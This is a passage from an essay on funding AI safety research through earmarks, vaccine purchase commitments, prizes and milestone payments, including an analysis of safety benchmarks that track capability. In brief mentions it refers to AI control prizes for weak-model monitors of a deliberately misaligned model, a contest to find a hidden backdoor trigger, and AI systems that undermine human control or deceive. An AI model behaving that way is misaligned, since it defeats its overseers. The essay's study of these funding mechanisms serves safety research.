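This hidden earmark can direct more new money to a topic than an open one. In the earlier example, a £300,000 grant for interpretability raised a group's spending on the subject by only £120,000. If the government instead gives £300,000 with no restrictions to a group that would put 90% of any extra money into interpretability, spending on the subject rises by £270,000.

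Myers and Tham similarly conclude from their survey that a grant's terms probably matter more by changing who applies than by changing what the winners do. The same pattern appears on a larger scale at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which let its investigators study what they liked but mostly appointed people in a few areas, such as cell and molecular biology, neurobiology and immunology.

Resolution's grant fits this pattern. Irving has worked on debate between AI systems as a way to supervise them. Daniel Murfet, another founder, gave up a tenured post to apply singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, to alignment. Both subjects are on Resolution's list. Scalable oversight and debate were also prominent in the questions UK AISI published for the Alignment Project. Much the same agenda has therefore received funding twice, first through an open list of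 questions and then through a grant to a chosen organisation.

The second route is harder for outsiders to challenge. Researchers who think a targeted call asks the wrong questions can read it and object, as the microbiologists did over biodefence. When a funder announces only names, critics have to infer the agenda, and any objection sounds like an attack on the people funded. A public body that funds people could reduce this problem by publishing what each of them has worked on for the past five years and how much of its money goes to each approach as a result.

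## Payment for results: vaccine purchase commitments, prizes and AI safety

Outcome-based funding requires less trust in researchers' judgement than choosing researchers in advance, because the funder names a result, promises a sum and pays whoever delivers. One of the best-documented examples is a $1.5 billion promise to buy vaccines for poor countries.

### How the vaccine commitment worked

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged money for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies had little reason to serve these countries because families and governments there could pay little. Also, once a company had built a factory, buyers could press it for a price that didn't cover the investment, which economists call a hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain in *Advance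 Market Commitments* that a binding promise made before the company invests reduces this problem.

Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009. According to Gavi's *How it works* and *Pneumococcal AMC process sheet*, it worked as follows.

1. The World Health Organization (WHO) wrote a specification for the vaccine, and an independent committee checked each product against it.
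2. A manufacturer promised to supply a certain number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each.
3. In return, it got a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the 200 million doses that poor countries needed each year. A promise of 50 million doses earned a quarter of the fund, or $375 million.
4. The fund topped up the price of the first doses to $7. When a manufacturer had used up its share, it had to keep supplying at $3.50 or less.

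With a top-up of $3.50 a dose, $375 million covers about 107 million doses, or 21% of the 500 million that the manufacturer has promised over ten years. The average price over the whole contract is then $4.25 a dose.

The third step matters most because, under Gavi's rule, a manufacturer that wanted more of the fund had to promise more vaccine. If the fund had topped up every dose until the money ran out, a single manufacturer could have built a small factory and still collected the full $1.5 billion, only more slowly.

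Pfizer and GSK each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010 and later promised more. By 2016 more than 160 million doses of the vaccine a year were going to 60 of the 73 eligible countries. By 2018 nearly half of the children in the eligible countries were getting the full course. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 with a vaccine reportedly priced at $2 a dose.

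### What the commitment changed

Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, at a cost of only $83 for each year of healthy life. The commitment can't be credited with all of this benefit, because some of the vaccine would have reached poor countries anyway. Kremer and colleagues say they have no valid counterfactual for when companies would have developed the vaccines without the commitment, or at what price.

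The best comparison they had was the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a purchase commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. This is useful evidence, but the two vaccines may have differed in other ways, and all three economists had helped design the commitment. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside evaluation, called for robustness checks on their estimates.

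Critics object that the money rewarded research companies had already done. Pfizer's and GSK's vaccines were about to reach the market when the scheme began, according to The Pharma Letter's *Gavi pneumonia vaccine pledge wins qualified support from MSF* (2020). The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the two companies received more than $1.2 billion in subsidies that Gavi should have kept for a truly new product (MSF Access Campaign). The charity also argued that the scheme's designers set the price too high because they lacked data on production costs, and that the companies had cut it by only about 15% in a decade (MSF Access Campaign, 2020).

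Kremer and colleagues accept part of this. They call the vaccine a "technologically close target" and think at least one company would probably have taken less. They defend the price on the grounds that a refusal would have been far worse than an overpayment. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would stay out, although the 4% figure depends on what donors would have done with the savings.

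The critics are right about the commitment's effect on research, though the economists are probably right about its effect on manufacturing. According to IP Watch's *Gavi, Gates deploy industry-favoured incentive for vaccines to poor countries* (2009), Gavi's launch statement described the aim as "late-stage development and manufacture". The commitment therefore provides little evidence about whether a promised payment can make scientists take up a neglected problem. Even the Serum Institute's vaccine, the one clear newcomer, also received substantial direct funding.

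Commercial and political incentives led to the choice of an easy target. A company with a nearly finished product has more reason to lobby for a commitment than one with an early idea, and politicians prefer results that arrive while they are in office. Lobbying can also shape the specification, since each company wants one that fits its own product and excludes its rivals'. The same pressures direct ordinary earmarks to projects with political supporters.

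### Who bears the risk

A prize shifts the financial risk of failed research from the funder, who bears it under a grant, to the researchers. Suppose a team would spend £1 million on a project with a 10% chance of winning. The prize would have to be at least £10 million for the team to break even on average. The team also has to find the £1 million up front, with a 90% chance of losing it. A team that dislikes risk will want considerably more than £10 million, and most university groups could not enter however large the prize.

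Milestone payments split the risk between the funder and the team. Suppose the first stage of the project costs £200,000 and one team in five passes it, while the second costs £800,000 and half of the remaining teams succeed. The funder could pay £1 million for passing the first stage and another £1.6 million for the final result. A team would break even on average at each stage but would need only £200,000 upfront, because the first payment would cover the second stage. The funder, however, would pay £1 million to each team that passes the first stage but fails the second.

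Gavi now uses milestones in a scheme to expand vaccine manufacturing in Africa. Under terms that went to its board in December 2025, a manufacturer receives $10 million to $25 million when the WHO approves its vaccine, and further payments for each dose (Gavi, 2025). The manufacturer still has to finance everything up to approval. A team funded by the Alignment Project risks much less if it misses a milestone, because it is paid monthly.

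Some people enter contests even when the expected winnings are too small to justify the work. ARC Prize 2025 was a competition to build AI systems that solve abstract puzzles, a test of capability rather than safety. It attracted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Apart from separate awards for papers, five teams shared $50,000 for their scores, an average of about $34 for each team that entered, and the grand prize went unclaimed (ARC Prize). A funder can get a lot of work for little money this way, but only from people who have another income and like the problem.

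In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney suggests that donors with fast-growing investments should prefer prizes because they can keep the money invested until someone wins. A commenter on the essay replied that this works only if the donor expects higher returns than the entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, £2 million next year is worth no more to an entrant than £1 million today.

### Fewer promises, narrower effort

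Payment for results should weaken the incentive to overpromise, because the funder pays nothing for a promised breakthrough. The funder also doesn't have to guess which of 800 proposals overstate their chances of success, so it avoids selecting over-optimistic bids, which is what inflates rail forecasts. A team without its own money still has to persuade an investor, but an investor who believes an inflated claim loses their own money.

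The drawback of paying for results is that people work on whatever the funder measures. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard analysis in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker has several tasks, but the employer can measure the results of only some of them.

A team might willingly do ten months of work on a fixed grant, split between making a chatbot's safeguards pass a known set of attacks, which the funder can measure, and finding weaknesses that nobody has thought of, which the funder can't. If the team enjoys both equally, it will divide its time as the funder asks. But if the funder adds even a small bonus for the known attacks, the team can earn more by moving every month to them, without making the work less pleasant, so it stops looking for unknown weaknesses. A larger bonus would get the team to do more work on the known attacks, but it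 still wouldn't spend any time on unknown ones.

Usually the two tasks compete less completely. If the funder can measure only the first, the best payment for an extra month of effort on it is

*p* = (*B*₁ − *sB*₂) / (1 + *rσ*²*k*).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what an extra month of work on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the funder, and *s* is how many months of unmeasured work each extra measured month displaces. In the denominator, *r* is the team's dislike of risk, *σ*² is the amount of luck in the measurement, and *k* is how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. Luck lowers the best payment because the funder has to compensate a cautious team for bearing that risk.

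Suppose luck doesn't affect the measured result, a month of work on the known attacks is worth £10,000, and each such month displaces half a month of other work. If a month of the other work is worth £8,000, the funder should pay £6,000. If it is worth £20,000, the funder should pay nothing for the measured result and give a fixed grant instead. If work on the measured task helps the other work, *s* is negative and the payment should be higher.

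Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An AI safety funder could pay one team for passing a test and give another a fixed grant to find out what the test misses. The bonus could still attract people to the first team, but it could not draw the second team away from its own project.

### Results that a funder can specify

A mathematical proof is the easiest safety result to buy because a small program can check it, as in ARIA's plan. But the funder still has to choose a theorem worth proving, and would pay as much for a proof about an unrealistic model of the world as for a proof about a realistic one.

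A defence that survives independent attack is nearly as clear a target if the funder fixes the attackers' budget, access and time. The attackers need a reward for succeeding, or a weak attack will make a weak defence look strong. Delaney makes a similar proposal for AI control. A team would build a monitor from a weak model to catch harmful actions by a stronger, deliberately misaligned model. The monitor would have to achieve a set reliability within a set computing budget.

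"Solve alignment" is a much worse target. Delaney doubts that anyone can write a detailed technical specification for it, and considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that a varied panel of safety researchers would award only if they agreed with high certainty that alignment had been solved. The panel could reject an entry that met the written rules without solving the problem. But using a panel also brings back some of the incentive to impress, because entrants will try to guess what the judges like.

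Subjective judging can go badly wrong even with an experienced organiser. The essay *Pulling on AI safety with money*, which favours very large outcome payments, describes a contest by XPRIZE, a foundation that runs technology prizes. XPRIZE added rules partway through, and many competitors dropped out. Several finalists met the objective criteria but failed a subjective assessment, and nobody won the grand prize. Entrants who have spent their own money have much more to lose from such problems than grant-holders do.

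Prizes best suit safety problems that have a reliable score, but a commenter on the same essay noted that an AI system may already be able to work on these by trying many variations and keeping the best. A prize may then mostly pay for computing time, which is fine if the funder needs the answer but does little to build a community of researchers.

### Safety benchmarks as payment targets

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, already produce a number that payment could be tied to, but many "safety" scores rise whenever a model becomes more capable. To test this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined the results of 12 ordinary capability benchmarks into a single score for each model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results on which models differ most. For 26 chat models, this score captured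 about 71% of the variation in results. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking on capability.

In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer result. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score lower on safety.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
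|---|---|
| Questions on long documents, used in research on scalable oversight (QuALITY) | 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Conversation that people should prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks (GCG) | −28% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (Sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

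For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 68% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half the safety benchmarks mainly track capability or the computing power used in training. A funder that paid for higher TruthfulQA scores could end up rewarding a company for training a bigger model that it was going to train anyway. NSF's rule against counting general performance gains as safety research addresses the same problem at the application stage.

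The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. Suppose model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, while model B assigns 85% and is right 95% of the time. Only A is perfectly calibrated, but B gets a better Brier score because it is more accurate. This popular measure averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better, and it gives A 0.24 and B about 0.06. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and Brier scores in language models, compared with 20% between accuracy and a measure that isolates calibration.

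A benchmark with a low correlation can still be a poor target. A model that knows no biology gets an excellent score on the weapons test, so a funder would also have to require that the model stays useful. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave highly correlated properties alone, because more capable models will probably improve on them without the researchers' help, but those properties can still be important. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so a funder would need to repeat the calculation with current ones.

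The obvious remedy is for the prize organiser to have every team improve the same model and to pay for the difference. Ren and colleagues are sceptical of such conventions because researchers have often dropped them in follow-up work, but the organiser can make the rule a condition of payment. Testing entries with new attacks after the deadline would also help. In Ren and colleagues' study, resistance to old, fixed sets of attacks mostly tracked capability, while resistance to jailbreaks did not.

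Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of "safetywashing", their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. Payment for results removes the need for a persuasive application, but if the benchmark is badly chosen, the funder still pays for capability gains as if they were safety progress.

### What AI safety prizes have paid for

The White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026 shows that even a carefully designed prize can reward something its funder did not expect. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit unconnected with ARC Prize, wants to predict whether an AI system would undermine human control in rare situations that testers may never produce. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* sets a much simpler problem as a first step. Contestants receive a small neural network with random weights and must estimate its average output over random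 inputs.

The crude method is sampling, which means running the network many times and averaging. The Center hoped for methods that work out the answer from the weights instead. AIcrowd, the company hosting the contest, scores each network as

score = average squared error × max(0.5, share of the computing budget used),

and the lowest score wins. With plain sampling, half as many runs give twice the squared error, so a contestant gets the same score from half the budget as from all of it. Doing better requires a better method. To stop contestants from tuning their entries to known examples, the final ranking uses networks that nobody has seen.

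The Center allowed any method but said it strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling. In the first phase, the leading entries were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, which favours the methods the Center wanted to encourage. They also banned any computation that their counting software could not track. The Center had warned that it might change the networks between rounds and that contestants could cheat the counter, but some contestants still had to rewrite their programs to stay in.

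The contest offered $50,000 in the first phase and $100,000 in the second. The Alignment Research Center reserved $30,000 of this for the methods that most improve its understanding. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the Center awards this money at its own discretion. This is a sensible response to the problem Holmström and Milgrom described. The score measures accuracy, but the Center also wants ideas it can extend to trained networks, so a separate payment gives contestants a reason to explain their work.

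Other AI safety prizes vary widely in how precisely they define success. Delaney describes a contest, run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, to find a trigger hidden in a model. Martian, an AI company, is offering a much larger prize for interpretability, focused on models that write code because people can test code. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announces prizes for finished research on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023) describes an earlier contest on image-recognition networks.

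| Prize | Money | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| White-Box Estimation Challenge, 2026 | $150,000 | Mostly an automatic score |
| Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel | $50,000 | Finding the hidden trigger |
| Martian | $1 million | Progress on broad goals, such as methods that work across models |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, July and September 2026 | $75,000 | Existing work that the fund's manager judges valuable |
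| CNN Interpretability Competition, 2023–24 | $8,000 | Interpreting image-recognition networks |

Most of these sums are too small to change a laboratory's research agenda. A 10% chance of winning the White-Box Challenge's $50,000 first prize is worth $5,000, which would not pay a researcher for long. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's multimillion-dollar prize for inspections between AI developers is a stronger incentive, but it pays for cooperation between companies more than for research.

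Harms's awards went to work that researchers had already done, so the awards could not have caused it. Harms hopes prizes will become regular, predictable and large enough for people to aim for them, but describes the current awards as ad hoc and the product of one person's perspective. A researcher planning next year's work therefore can't count on one.

### Proposals to buy safety technology

Purchase commitments for AI safety are still only proposals. Kraprayoon's example is a government commitment to buy secure computing clusters for training large models. Delaney suggests a commitment to buy a set number of devices that would prevent a data centre from training new AI models while still letting it run existing ones. *Pulling on AI safety with money* proposes spending a few million dollars on experts who would list desirable outcomes and put a price on each, with billions to follow.

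The first two proposals resemble the vaccine scheme because they involve products that a buyer can count. A funder that wants many secure data centres can reserve its money for manufacturers that promise to supply many devices, as Gavi did with doses. A prize suits a research finding better than a promise to buy in bulk, because once someone has published a way to detect deception in a model, more copies cost nothing.

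Vaccine buyers also had to contribute to the price. Kremer and colleagues regard this as an important test for products that are far from the market, because a product can meet a technical specification even if nobody wants to use it. An AI safety funder could pay most of the cost of a monitoring tool and require the AI company or data centre that installs it to pay the rest. Few buyers would want a tool that passed every test but made models too slow, so its maker would earn little.

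Funders must still choose the right target years in advance. Delaney warns that interpretability research may change direction within a year and leave a prize for a particular approach much less relevant. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) found that the best terms for a purchase commitment depend heavily on how far along the product's development is. For a distant target, they want purchase commitments to supplement direct research funding, because someone still has to pay for the early work.
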